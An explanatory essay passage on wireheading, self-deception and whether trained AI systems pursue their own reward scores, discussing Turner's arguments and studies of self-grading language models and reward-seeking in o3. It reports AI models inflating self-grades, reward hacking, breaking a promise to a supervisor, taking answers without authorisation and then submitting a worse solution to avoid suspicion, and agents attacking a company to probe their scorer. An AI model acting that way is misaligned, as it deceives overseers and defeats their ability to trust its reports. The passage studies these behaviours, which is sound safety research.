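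The paper on reward tampering describes another approach, in which the agent maximises the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. On the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that she would then have made diamonds valuable, so it collects diamonds. Avoiding her would not change what she would have done, but the agent might still have an incentive to find that out sooner, for instance by interrogating her forcefully. It might also ignore a real correction that she would not have made if it had followed the harmless policy.

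### Whether the function refers to the world

When a utility function scores a model, the model's errors carry over to the score. Hibbard imagines a function that returns 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. The designer cannot know in advance how the agent will represent John, so she has to supply a description that the agent matches to part of the model it learns. The description might match nothing, or several things. If it matched the reading on John's heart monitor, the agent would have an incentive to tamper with the monitor, because its utility function would return 1 for a faked healthy reading.

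This is worse than an ordinary mistake about how the world works. Hibbard mentions that a series of coincidences could make an agent think one of its actions affects something it doesn't. Such an agent still wants accurate predictions, so further evidence is likely to correct it. But an agent that has matched "health" with the monitor may predict everything correctly, including John's death, and never find a reason to change its goal.

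An agent scored on its beliefs might also tamper with its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that returns the first number would give 0.9 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, although the agent is equally confident in both cases. If the agent maximised the score its later beliefs would get, it would have an incentive to adopt whichever model gave the higher number.

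The remedy is again to judge by what the agent has now, in this case its predictive model. The agent scores each future by the beliefs its present model would form there. Someone offered the drug LSQ could likewise ask what she would now conclude from the evidence she will have, rather than what she will conclude under the drug.

But an agent that foresees how a new predictive model would change its later choices may have an incentive to keep its current one, and so might resist training that would improve it. An agent that ignores this effect has no incentive to influence the model, provided that its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, if the reward function misinterprets some of the agent's beliefs, the agent can score well by getting into situations that lead it to form those beliefs.

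In a 2017 post, *Stable Pointers to Value*, Abram Demski compares the remedy to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. A reward-maximiser tries to get a high number from "the function in the utility module", whatever that function turns out to be, while an agent that judges by its present function uses the function that is there. This solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when nobody can write the function down, and the designer can only point the agent to something outside itself, such as a person it should satisfy. The agent may then have an incentive to make that person easier to satisfy.

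Even in the easy problem, the agent applies its utility function to a representation of the world, since it has no other access to the world. The remedy lets the agent predict that a later representation will be wrong and assign the error no utility, but only for differences that its present model represents. An agent whose model does not distinguish John's health from the monitor cannot prefer one to the other. If it later learns to tell them apart, its old function will not determine which to value, because that function applied to a model in which they were the same thing. Everitt and Hutter list this problem, known as ontology identification, among those they have not shown their agent to avoid. Theorem 16 does not solve it either, because it assumes that the original function still applies to whatever the agent later learns.

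## Whether a consequentialist should ever deceive herself

The false belief in option A doesn't improve the world, but some false beliefs do. A patient who overestimates her chance of recovery may keep up her exercises and recover sooner. A consequentialist who judges acts by their expected utility has to count effects like this, so she cannot rule out self-deception in advance.

A consequentialist can rule out deceiving herself merely to raise her own expectations. Suppose a novelist has a half-written book. A pill that convinced her it was already a masterpiece would feel like success, but she would stop writing. Apart from any value in the pleasant feeling, it would do her no good. Another pill would convince her that the finished book will win a prize, and this would raise her chance of finishing from 0.4 to 0.7. If a finished book is worth 10, the second pill is worth 3 by her present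 credences. The prize adds almost nothing to this figure, since she now thinks she has almost no chance of winning it. An agent who wanted high expectations would instead choose whichever pill gave her the rosier belief.

### James's climber

William James gave a famous example of a belief that brings success, in a passage reprinted in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*. He imagined climbing in the Alps and getting into a position he could escape only by a terrible leap. He had never made one like it, so he had no evidence that he could. Confidence would steady his feet. But if he had just read *The Ethics of Belief*, in which Clifford condemned the shipowner, he might think it sinful to act on an unverified assumption. He would then hesitate until he was exhausted and trembling, jump in despair, and fall.

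Suppose that a climber on a ledge has a 0.6 chance of making a leap if she judges her chance accurately, but a 0.75 chance if she is 0.95 confident. If survival counts as 1 and a fall as 0, her overconfidence would raise her expected utility by 0.15.

However, a belief about her own ability will probably outlast that one leap. On other days she will come to gaps that she could avoid by taking a path with a 0.9 chance of getting her down safely. If she accurately puts her chance of making the leap at 0.6, she will take the path, but if she falsely puts it at 0.95, she will leap.

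| | Chance of survival with an accurate credence | Chance of survival with false confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap she has to make | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Leap she could avoid | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

If a fraction *f* of the gaps leave her no choice, false confidence changes her average chance of survival by

0.15*f* − 0.15(1 − *f*) = 0.3*f* − 0.15.

This is positive only if *f* is more than one half. Most climbers can usually find a way round, so for them the belief does more harm than good on average, unless they can acquire it on the ledge and lose it afterwards. James's climber was already stuck, which is why the case for confidence looks so strong.

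The loss arises only because her credence is above 0.9. If a credence of 0.85 were enough to steady her feet, she would still take the path whenever there was one, and the false belief would do no harm in these choices. If 0.75 were enough, the belief would be accurate, because holding it would give her a 0.75 chance. A credence of 0.6 would be just as accurate if she held it, so she cannot use her evidence to decide which to adopt. Choosing the more hopeful one is not self-deception, and it is hard to see how Clifford could object to it.

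Before she settles for a false belief, she should also look for honest ways to get the same effect. If practising on low boulders would raise her chance to 0.75, she could have that same chance on the ledge and still judge the paths correctly. The case for self-deception depends on her having no such alternative.

### Confidence and weak will

Confidence can also make up for a lack of willpower. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model this in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), where a person's earlier self influences what her later self believes. The following figures simplify their model.

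Suppose a student can take a course in which the effort has a utility of −4 and passing has a utility of 10. When she plans in the spring, she gives both figures their full weight. In the autumn, when the effort is immediate, she will give the benefit only 0.6 of its weight. If her chance of passing is 0.6, the course's expected utility in the spring is 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2. But in the autumn she will discount the expected benefit of 6 to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is less than 4, and drop out. If she then believed that her chance was 0.75, the discounted benefit would be 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5, and she would do the work. So in the spring she has a reason to want to be overconfident in the autumn.

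Bénabou and Tirole suppose that she can affect what she will remember. Say that each spring her teacher warns half the students that they will struggle, and that those students have a 0.6 chance of passing while the others have a 0.9 chance. If she makes a habit of forgetting warnings, she will never remember one in the autumn. She knows she has this habit, so she won't treat the absence of a remembered warning as evidence, and will put her chance of passing at the average, 0.75. That is enough to keep her working. The habit helps by raising her expectations in the years when she would otherwise give up. It doesn't raise them on average, because her credence would also average 0.75 if she remembered every warning.

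The habit does harm if warnings are common. If the teacher warns four students in five, the average chance is only 0.66, and in the autumn she will compare 0.6 × 6.6 = 3.96 with 4, so she will drop out even in years when he gave her no warning and the course was worth 5 to her. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that positive thinking can make a person better off but can also be self-defeating.

### False beliefs about morality

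The useful falsehood might concern morality itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people ought to get themselves to believe a different one. Suppose a consequentialist tends to miscalculate in her own favour. Out of every ten times she concludes that breaking a promise would be best, she is right twice and wrong eight times. Breaking the promise does 10 units of good each time she is right and 5 units of harm each time she is wrong. If she came to think that breaking promises was wrong in itself, she would forgo 20 units of good and prevent 40 of harm. Her theory therefore implies that she should want to believe something that is false according to the theory.

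Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, wrote in 1973 that its fate was "to usher itself from the scene". Parfit did not think this counted against the truth of such a theory. He imagined that Satan knew which theory was true and made belief in it have bad effects. People would then have good reason to believe another theory, but this would not make the true one false.

Parfit seems right about that, but the promise-breaker still has to decide what to do. She could adopt a policy of keeping her promises without recalculating. If she stuck to it, she would save the same 20 units without any false belief. She could also change the policy if her judgement improved, whereas someone who has forgotten why she adopted a belief cannot notice when it stops being useful. Self-effacement is a reason to abandon the theory only for people who cannot keep to a policy unless they think it has a deeper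 justification.

### Whether anyone can choose a belief

Williams also doubted that a person can simply decide what to believe. In *Deciding to Believe* (1973) he argued that to believe something is to take it to be true. If someone could acquire a belief at will, they could acquire it whether or not it was true. If they knew they had acquired it this way, they could not regard it as a belief about how things are.

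Williams considered a father who has every reason to think that his son is dead but wants to believe that he is alive. Such a father usually cares about the outcome. He wants his son to be alive, and he has no reason to visit a hypnotist, who could do nothing about that. But he might care only about his own expectations and want to be rid of the pain of thinking his son dead, and then a hypnotist could help him. Williams thought there was something deeply irrational even in this second project, because the false belief would conflict with so many true ones. The father would have to explain away the empty bedroom and the letters of condolence, and there would be no end to the true beliefs he had to destroy.

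A consequentialist can accept Williams's argument and still plan to change her beliefs indirectly. The climber at the edge of the gap cannot simply decide to have a credence of 0.95. But over a season, she could spend her time with reckless climbers and avoid accident reports.

In *Real Self-Deception* (1998), Alfred Mele addresses the puzzle of how anyone could knowingly carry out a plan to deceive herself. He thinks most self-deception involves no such plan. He cites an experiment by Ziva Kunda, who gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease linked to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. When Kunda described a milder danger, the difference between the two groups of women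 disappeared.

The heavy consumers may have read the article more critically, or less carefully. Neither explanation requires that they first believed it and then talked themselves out of it. If Mele is right, people seldom have to decide whether to deceive themselves, and more often have to decide how much effort to put into preventing it.

### The cold-water experiment

In another experiment, people seem to have deceived themselves. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. According to *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010), the experimenters then told the students about an inborn heart condition that shortened life and could be detected from how exercise changed a person's tolerance of cold. They told some students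 that a healthy heart increased tolerance after exercise, and others that a healthy heart decreased it. Everyone then spent a minute on an exercise bicycle and put an arm back in the water.

The students who thought longer was healthier kept their arms in about 12 seconds longer than before, on average. Those who thought shorter was healthier took them out about 8 seconds sooner. A wish to look tough could explain the first change but not the second. According to the website Exploring Your Mind, 29 of the 38 denied that the information had influenced them, and 60 per cent of those who denied it concluded that they had a healthy heart. A Stanford University News Service report adds that the few who admitted trying to influence the result had less confidence in the diagnosis.

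Their lack of confidence was reasonable, because a change in tolerance was evidence about the heart only if the student had not forced it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec model the motive by adding the ordinary utility of what a person does to the "diagnostic utility" of what it seems to tell her about herself. Suppose that spending 12 more seconds in the water has no effect on a student's heart but causes her pain that lowers her utility by 2, and that her peace of mind is worth 10 times her credence that her heart is healthy. If the longer time raises that credence from 0.5 to 0.8, she gains 3 in peace of mind, for a net gain of 1. If she realises that she forced it, her credence stays at 0.5 and she has a net loss of 2. With a real diagnosis the harm could be much greater, because a patient who cheated to get a good result might go without treatment she needed.

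Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers believed both that they had tried to shift their tolerance and that they had not, and were unaware of the first belief. Mele replies that the results don't require this. The students wanted good news and knew what would count as such, which could have led them to hold on without believing, at any level, that they were doing it on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think this explanation relies too heavily on motivation. To fake her tolerance, a student must register at some level when she would naturally have stopped, so her wish leads her to manufacture evidence and also biases how she interprets it. The experiment can't settle the matter because it measured the deniers' beliefs only through what they said and did.

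The study had only 38 participants, so it needed repeating. The closest thing to a replication is *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014). In its first experiment, women changed their pain tolerance in the direction associated with good skin in future, but their judgements of their own effort went in the opposite direction. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer) used a dot-tracking task in four experiments to test whether people can do this only when circumstances are vague enough to let them treat their own action as something they merely observed.

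Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also ran an experiment in which people repeatedly assessed their performance in a categorisation task. Financial incentives affected how much people deceived themselves, even though their assessments could not change how well they had done. Confidence was highest among people who deceived themselves moderately. Those who went further may not have believed what they were saying. The paper opens with a true story about a doctoral student with nothing to show for six years' work, who announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. She may have believed what she said, or she may have known that she was unlikely to finish. A climber whose confidence was only professed might lose it at the edge.

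### When the estimate is already wishful

So far, the test for self-deception has been its expected utility given the agent's present credences, but those credences may be wishful. Suppose only three in ten of the climber's gaps leave her no choice but to leap. Because she would like to be a bolder climber, she remembers the dramatic leaps, forgets the paths, and puts the figure at seven in ten. By her estimate, false confidence would raise her average chance of survival by 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.06, so she applies the test correctly and concludes that she should deceive herself. In fact, false confidence would lower that average by 0.06, since 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.15 = −0.06.

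This is the hardest objection to the test, because applying the test more carefully does not answer it. Clifford's shipowner could also have passed the test once he had stifled his doubts. Telling the climber to go by her evidence would not help, because she would rely on the same selective memories to identify it. Resolving to trust her present self over her future one, as the agents in the formal models do, would not help either, because her present self is mistaken.

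She can still allow for the fact that people in her position tend to fool themselves. If she thinks three in ten and seven in ten are equally likely, the expected gain from false confidence falls to zero, and even a small further doubt should decide her against it. She also has more reason for caution here than in most decisions, because a climber who overrates a path may learn from a bad descent, but one who has made herself overconfident is likely to credit a narrow escape to skill.

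It may also help to decide early. Kopylov and Noor (2009), in *Self-Deception and Choice*, model a person who makes plans in a calm state, later chooses where to go, and finally gives in to temptation there or resists it. When she chooses where to go, her desires prompt her to find respectable reasons for going where the temptation is. A dieter choosing between a salad bar and a cake shop may go to the salad bar. If the cake shop also sells salad, she can tell herself that she is going there for the salad. So she might be better off with fewer options, and while calm she has a reason to limit them. Likewise, the climber could promise her partner, while they are still in the valley, that she will always take the path if there is one. But Kopylov and Noor assume that the person foresees her temptations accurately while calm, whereas the climber with the selective memory was already biased when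 she made her plans.

### Praise for good bets and for good results

If the climber cannot check her own estimates, other people may be able to, and their praise and blame affect whether a wishful estimate benefits her. In *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, Tomasik (2013) compares praising an agent for choosing the option with the highest expected value with praising her for good results. He thinks a consequentialist should choose between them by asking which will lead to better choices in future.

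Praising people for results works well when a choice comes up often and failure is not a disaster. In Tomasik's example, Mariko's family fishes for a living, and she tries to kill the catch quickly so that the fish do not suffocate. She succeeds 99 times in 100, and each success counts as +1. A failure counts as −1 because it may be worse than leaving the fish alone, which counts as 0. Trying averages 0.98, so if praise and blame simply follow the results, she will learn to keep trying even if nobody knows the probabilities.

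Praising results goes wrong when luck matters more. Tomasik imagines a fair coin that sends one more chicken to a factory farm if it lands heads and spares two if it lands tails. Each toss spares half a chicken on average, but someone who praised results would criticise the right choice half the time. The person tossing the coin might get discouraged and stop, especially if she feels losses more keenly than gains. The problem is worse for rare choices, which can't be repeated many times to find out how dangerous they are. Tomasik recalls Noam Chomsky's view that the leaders who brought about the Cuban Missile Crisis do not escape blame just because no nuclear war followed.

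Praising people for the expected value of their actions avoids these mistakes, but it allows what Tomasik calls "cheating". An agent can adjust her beliefs until they favour the option she already preferred, then claim credit for following them. Tomasik notes that people usually condemn this rather than count it as good intentions. But they have to detect it first, and a shipowner who has sincerely convinced himself will not appear to be cheating.

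Tomasik thinks it is harder to cheat a system that learns from results. He may be right, but the students in the cold-water experiment managed it. The result they could observe was how long they tolerated the cold, and they changed that without changing the condition of their hearts. Praise for results protects against wishful thinking only if the people giving it can see the outcome itself, not just a sign of it that the agent controls.

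He recommends a mixture that depends on how much people already know and how often they can try again. A companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering suggests how results can help expose a wishful estimate. Bob, a doctor, can use a procedure that will cause 10 minutes of pain, or one that he thinks has a 0.1 chance of causing 20 minutes and otherwise causes none. He chooses the second, which has an expected 2 minutes of pain, but the patient suffers for 20 minutes. According to the essay, Bob chose well, but if his probabilities were inaccurate, the bad result may be a reason to revise them.

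Suppose a colleague has a credence of 0.1 that Bob's figure is wishful and the true chance of pain is 0.6. If so, the procedure would cause an expected 12 minutes of pain, and Bob should have avoided it. After one failure, the colleague's credence should rise to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4. After a second, it should be 0.036/(0.036 + 0.009) = 0.8. She need not blame Bob for either piece of bad luck, but by then she has good reason to question how he arrived at his figure of 0.1.

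The climber can't wait for a second failure, because the first would probably kill her. She would have to use other climbers' results, including those of climbers who fell.

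## Whether trained AI systems pursue their own scores

Tomasik's question about what to praise also arises in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores what the system does, and a training algorithm makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Ring and Orseau's reward agent and the hedonistic chess player pursue their own scores because theorists defined them that way. A language model's goals, if it has any, come from training rather than from a definition, so the theorems apply to it only if training on a reward produces an agent that pursues reward.

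### What reward does to a network

REINFORCE is one of the simplest training algorithms. Let *a* be something the network does, π(*a*) the probability it gave to doing it, *r* the reward that followed, and *b* an average of recent rewards. The algorithm changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, by

α × (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*a*).

Here ∇ log π(*a*) is the direction of change that makes *a* more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 when it puts trash in a can and 0 otherwise, and it succeeds half the time. Then *b* is 0.5, so *r* − *b* is 0.5 after a success, which makes the robot more likely to repeat what it did, and −0.5 after a failure, which makes it less likely to. The reward determines how the network changes, but the network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or predict it.

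Alex Turner argues from this mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. A robot that left the trash on the floor and pressed its trainer's reward button would be a reward optimizer. Turner thinks this kind of training is unlikely to produce such a robot. While a robot in training puts trash away, its computations mostly concern trash, and the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that a button controls its reward, but it has never had a habit of acting for the sake of the button. It may even have a reason not to press the button, since, like the realistic agent, it can foresee that doing so would turn it into a robot that neglects trash.

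Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually learn the policy that gets the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. If the most rewarding thing were a drug on another continent, an algorithm covered by such a theorem would eventually send the agent there. A real agent that tried every action would destroy itself before it got there. Reward also can't strengthen an action that the agent never takes, and an action with a probability of one in a million has a 99 per cent chance of never occurring in 10,000 trials.

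Training favours agents that get reward, but those agents need not want reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, training favours wanting the goal just as strongly as wanting reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training also favours wanting red objects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that got reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, so it had adopted neither the reward nor the coin as its goal.

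Turner accepts that wanting reward is possible. If you think "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" before you eat it, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others, and you become slightly more inclined to act for reward. He also accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that training makes any real system more like AIXI.

### Outcomes and evaluations of plans

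Turner draws a related distinction between caring about an outcome and caring about an evaluation of one's plans. Suppose a mother can choose whether her son will care about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Only caring about her judgement would give him a reason to look for ways to fool her.

The boy who cares about work still evaluates his plans. Before a mathematics lesson, he might predict that talking to his friends about a video game will distract him, and so walk away. He uses the evaluation to choose, but he isn't trying to make it high. Using an evaluation to choose differs from trying to make it high in the same way that maximising expected utility differs from maximising expected perceived utility, except that the evaluation may be somebody else's. Turner concludes that designers should not try to build agents that aim to have their plans rated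 highly, since such agents would search for the rater's mistakes.

However, a mother who can influence her son only through praise may fail to make him care about work. If she praises him whenever his light is on late, he may come to care about keeping the light on. He would not want to deceive her, but he would not learn any mathematics. Giving an agent a goal in the world removes one motive for deception, but it may be the wrong goal.

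### Why language models may be different

Turner's point about red objects assumes that reward and the goal always coincide in training, but real graders make mistakes. Suppose that in 95 coding tasks out of 100 the grader passes exactly the work the user wanted, and that in the other 5 it passes only work that exploits a flaw in its tests. A model that always does what the user wants will pass 95 tasks, while a model that works out what the grader will accept can pass all 100. Training then favours the second model, provided the network sometimes behaves this way to begin with.

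Training on varied tasks also favours the grader-tracking model. Skill at sorting lists is reinforced only in tasks that involve sorting, but working out what the grader checks can be useful in every task. Turner accepted in 2022 that variety could have this effect, but added that a broad range of tasks selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities.

He has since given up another part of the argument. In 2022 he expected an agent to acquire its main goals before it learned about reward, just as children love their friends before they hear of dopamine. But a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about the grader can therefore occur early in training and come just before a reward, as in the pizza example. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, but he still predicts that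 ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

Turner was also writing only about algorithms that do not themselves plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Even an algorithm like REINFORCE could train a network that plans, and those plans might aim at reward, so the algorithm alone does not determine the network's goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, agrees with Turner that trained agents often do not adopt their reward as their utility function, and writes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems pursue their own scores.

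### Models that grade themselves

In a simple experiment for *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Demitri Africa and Hans Ethan Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have roughly 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. The external score for the summaries was ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

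The training used REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples of a task. In two of the three conditions, the model answered and then graded its answer from 0 to 1.

| Does the model grade itself? | Source of the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No | External score | – |
| Yes | External score, ignoring the grade | about 0.55 |
| Yes | The model's own grade | about 0.92 |

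Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. When Llama's reward on the summarising task was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from an external source.

Africa and Ting also prove a lemma that predicts the inflation. Suppose an agent can always get the maximum reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and can expect at most *r* from honest work. As with the hedonistic agent, manipulating at every step then gives the highest possible total reward. A single honest step lowers that total by at least 1 − *r*, which is 0.8 if *r* is 0.2. But the lemma only describes the best policy for getting reward. It doesn't establish that a training algorithm will find that policy, or that a network that follows it has reward as its goal.

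The REINFORCE formula gives a more direct explanation. If the recent average is 0.7, a self-grade of 1 makes *r* − *b* equal to 0.3, so the model becomes more likely to give that grade again. A grade of 0.5 makes it −0.2, so that grade becomes less likely. Once the model always gives itself 1, the average also approaches 1 and *r* − *b* approaches 0. Training then stops changing anything, including the summaries, because good and bad summaries get the same reward. When the reward does not depend on the grade, the formula on average does not directly push grades up or down.

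The most informative comparison in the experiment is between the two self-grading conditions, which use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade controls the reward. The extra inflation of about 0.37 is therefore due to that control. Part of it came from higher grades and the rest from worse summaries. If accuracy was about 0.20 when the grade did not affect the reward, the average grade was about 0.75 in that condition and about 0.2 higher when the grade was the reward.

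The inflation of 0.55 had no such cause, and Africa and Ting attribute it to the models' overconfidence. Some of the inflation may be due to ROUGE, which can give a low score to a good summary that is worded differently from the reference summary. This problem affects both self-grading conditions, so it matters less for the difference between them.

On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks lower the reward a model expects from honest work, which makes a guaranteed reward more attractive. A simpler possible explanation is that models that are good at a task have less room to inflate their grades, because a grade cannot exceed 1 and so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. Mistral, for instance, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so its inflation there was at most 0.25. It could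 answer accurately and still inflate its grades because the answer and the grade were separate outputs.

The experiment also made manipulation unusually easy, because the model only had to write a higher number. As Africa and Ting acknowledge, larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. A model that had learned that its grades would influence whether people used it might inflate them even if they had no effect on its reward.

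### Exploiting a score and wanting it

Llama exploited its score when it graded its poor summaries near 1, which is wireheading in the broad sense. It wanted the score only if it was disposed to do whatever it thought would raise the score. Suppose Llama learned that a grade of 0 would now earn the highest reward. If it wanted reward, it would start giving itself 0, but if it had only acquired a habit of writing high grades, it would keep writing 1 until further training changed the habit. Africa and Ting did not test this, and Turner's theory predicts their results just as well as a theory on which the models wanted reward.

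Much larger models also exploit their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that when the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their training tasks, known as reward hacking, also behaved worse in other situations. Telling a model during training that such exploits were acceptable reduced this effect, which suggests that the harm depends partly on how the model interprets the exploit.

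In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how their scorer worked, and that they knew the attack was out of scope. An agent can't investigate a scorer without representing it in some way, so this behavior is better evidence of an interest in scores than a habit of writing high grades is.

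Reward hacking doesn't settle what trained AI systems ultimately want. Turner distinguishes exploiting a badly specified task from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, and thinks nearly everything people call reward hacking is the former. A model that writes "to get a high score, I should do this" may be using "a high score" to mean success at the task, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or seeking the score for some further purpose. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a model whose training had encouraged increasingly serious exploits altered its own reward function in well under 1 per cent of trials.

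### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a test of whether a model pursues what its grader rewards. The test changes the model's beliefs about the grader and checks whether its behaviour changes too. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour changes. The test does not depend on interpreting the model's stated reasons.

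Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs by further training, using thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. They did not simply describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one transcript and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. A model that tries to please evaluators has a strong reason to pass a test for that tendency, because passing would please them.

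A model told only that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. To prevent this, the documents always give two parties opposing preferences. For example, one copy of the model learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. If the grader's preference influences the model more than the leadership's, the first copy will use double quotation marks more often than the second.

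The study mainly tested four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning and without any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Behaviour changed much less over training when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, which is evidence against the explanation that later versions simply learned the documents' contents better.

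In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not complete its coding task without breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
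|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. The 87 per cent figure was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so it had apparently already been behaving as if graders rewarded finishing, and it changed when it learned otherwise. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

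The late version comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, it usually kept its promise and so gave up the task. But the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which probably explains why both sets lowered the early version's rate. Keeping a promise because a grader approves also falls far short of seizing control of the reward signal. The test does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being changed, since both would respond to the documents the same way.

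Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three evaluations out of four. They blame this on the training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Another possibility is that the method is biased towards the grader. A constant bias would make it harder to say how much any one model favours its grader, but it would not explain why o3's tendency grew during training. That growth was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

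They also compared ordinary models with copies that other researchers had trained to exploit their graders. The average effect of the grader's supposed preference on one feature of coding style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained copy, but for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. So training a model to exploit its graders can make it respond more generally to what graders reward, though the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

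Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore helped the model score well, but it could do so whether the model pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

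### Believing a score

A system can pursue a high score without believing that it deserves one. In one transcript, the late version of o3 described its plan to break the promise as deception before carrying it out. In an episode that Højmark and colleagues recount, Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. These models resemble Ring and Orseau's reward agent, which can alter its reward without being deceived about what is happening, unlike the father who visits a hypnotist to be convinced that his son is alive.

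The self-grading models are better candidates for false belief, but a grade of 1 might be only a number that training has taught the model to write. One way to test this would be to let Llama choose between its own summary and a better one, where the choice would affect the user's satisfaction but earn Llama no reward either way. If it picked the better summary after grading its own near 1, it would not have believed the grade. The same test would be worth running on the models whose grades had no effect on their reward, since they overrated their summaries too.
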